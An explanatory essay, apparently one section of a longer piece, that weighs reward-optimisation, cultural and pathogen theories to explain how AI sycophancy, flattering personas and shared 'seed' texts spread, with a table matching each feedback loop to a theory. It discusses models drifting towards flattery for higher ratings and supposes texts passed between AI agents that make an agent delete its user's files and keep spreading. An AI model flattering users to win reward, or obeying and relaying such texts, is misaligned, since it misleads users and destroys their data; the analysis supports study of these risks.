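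Selection can act even when the variation is deliberate. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a language model altered the prompts of trading agents, and the market determined which prompts survived. The prompts evolved towards undesirable behaviour, although nobody had specified a goal and the agents had no information that they were under selection.

Another commenter objects that neither models nor companies have anything like a genome, which is copied almost exactly and changes by small accidents. On this view, an AI capable of general reasoning would adopt parasitic tactics when they served its goals and drop them when they didn't. Someone else replies that popular models earn money for their companies, which then use similar methods and data for the next models. Lewontin's conditions support the reply, because they require only that offspring resemble their parents.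 But the objection does suggest a useful test, since a tactic chosen for a purpose should disappear as soon as it stops working, whereas an inherited habit should fade over several generations. OpenAI's models kept using the word "goblin" after the company withdrew the persona that had been rewarded for it, which looks more like inheritance.

Douglas returned to this issue in *Optimisation* (May 2026), which contrasts behaviour guided by predictions with behaviour selected by past success. A hacker predicts what will break into a system, while bacteria become resistant to a drug without predicting anything. Selected behaviour needn't be intended, and it often fails in new circumstances. Douglas left readers to decide how far sycophancy belongs to either kind. The experiments with small open models favour selection and imitation, which explain the observed increases without assuming that any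 model wanted approval. These experiments don't rule out planning in more capable models.

Some commenters on the follow-up doubted that training a model is selection, because there is no pool of candidates from which some survive. Others replied that training in effect chooses among many possible small changes to the weights. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the doubters. It treats training a single model as development, like the growth of an animal, and uses "selection" only for whole models that companies copy, keep or abandon.

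The Price equation applies to responses during training, but the comparison with parasites also requires a lineage that loses its hosts when it harms them. Harming a user doesn't make a response less likely during training unless the harm lowers its reward.

Patterns can also recombine much more freely than most parasites. A user can paste together parts of three seeds and ask a model to merge them. Douglas guesses that this will matter less than it seems, partly because a strong sense of identity helps a persona spread and a mixture would lose it. There is little evidence for that guess. When agents on the simulated social network of Papadopoulos and colleagues mixed an idea with other topics, the idea stopped spreading, which shows that mixing can dilute a pattern. Free recombination is a bigger problem for the pathogen theory than for the cultural one, because it makes strains hard to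 identify but still lets researchers ask whether texts with a particular trait leave more copies than texts without it.

Companies also control the environment more than any doctor or farmer does. They can withdraw the model that personas run on, filter spiral texts out of training data or change how memory works, and Douglas recommends considering the last two. This makes forecasts from biology less reliable, since one decision at OpenAI can outweigh months of selection among users. Companies may not use this control against flattery, but sycophancy scores fell once companies measured sycophancy.

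Finally, unlike rabbits with myxomatosis, users can notice what is happening to them and object. This helps when the harm is obvious, but much less when a chatbot subtly takes the user's side.

### Which theory explains each loop

The same comparison can be useful for one loop and misleading for another.

| Loop | What explains most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings and preferences | Reward optimisation | A trait grows when it goes with higher reward, and harm matters only if it affects the reward |
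| Repeated training on engagement | Reward optimisation, perhaps with a pathogen-like limit | Users who leave stop supplying reward |
| Choice of which version to release | Reward optimisation | A company picks the best scorer from a few candidates |
| Spread of methods between companies | Cultural theory | Companies imitate each other and change what they copy on purpose |
| Seeds and spores | Cultural theory | People have reasons to share them, and models rebuild the same themes |
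| Texts that AI agents pass on | Pathogen theory | Copies are often exact, infections can be counted and a warning works like a vaccine |
| Model outputs in later training data | Cultural theory, in part | A model blends many sources, but hidden transfer depends on similar weights |

Pathogen theory adds almost nothing to the formula for reward training when a model is trained on ratings. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits that training increases even though the reward never targeted them. Biologists have used the same equation to study virulence, but it applies equally to the complexity of songs, so the shared equation doesn't make flattery a pathogen.

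The way a company counts engagement can create or remove a trade-off. Suppose users each give a flattering style 12 thumbs-ups a month and leave after five months on average, while they give a plain style 10 a month and stay for eight months. A company that compares monthly ratings will favour flattery, by 12 to 10. If it adds up each user's ratings over their whole stay, it will favour the plain style, by 80 to 60. The second method resembles R0, which multiplies the rate of transmission by the length of the infection. This method would limit flattery only if flattery made people leave.

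Pathogen theory is most useful for deciding what to count when studying seeds and spores, such as how many new users each post brings in. Cultural theory better explains why people share the texts and why similar personas appear among people who have never been in contact.

Pathogen theory works best for texts that pass between AI agents, but the limit it predicts on harm protects the agents more than their users. A text that disables an agent can't spread through it, but one that makes the agent delete its user's files can keep spreading until someone notices the loss and resets the agent.
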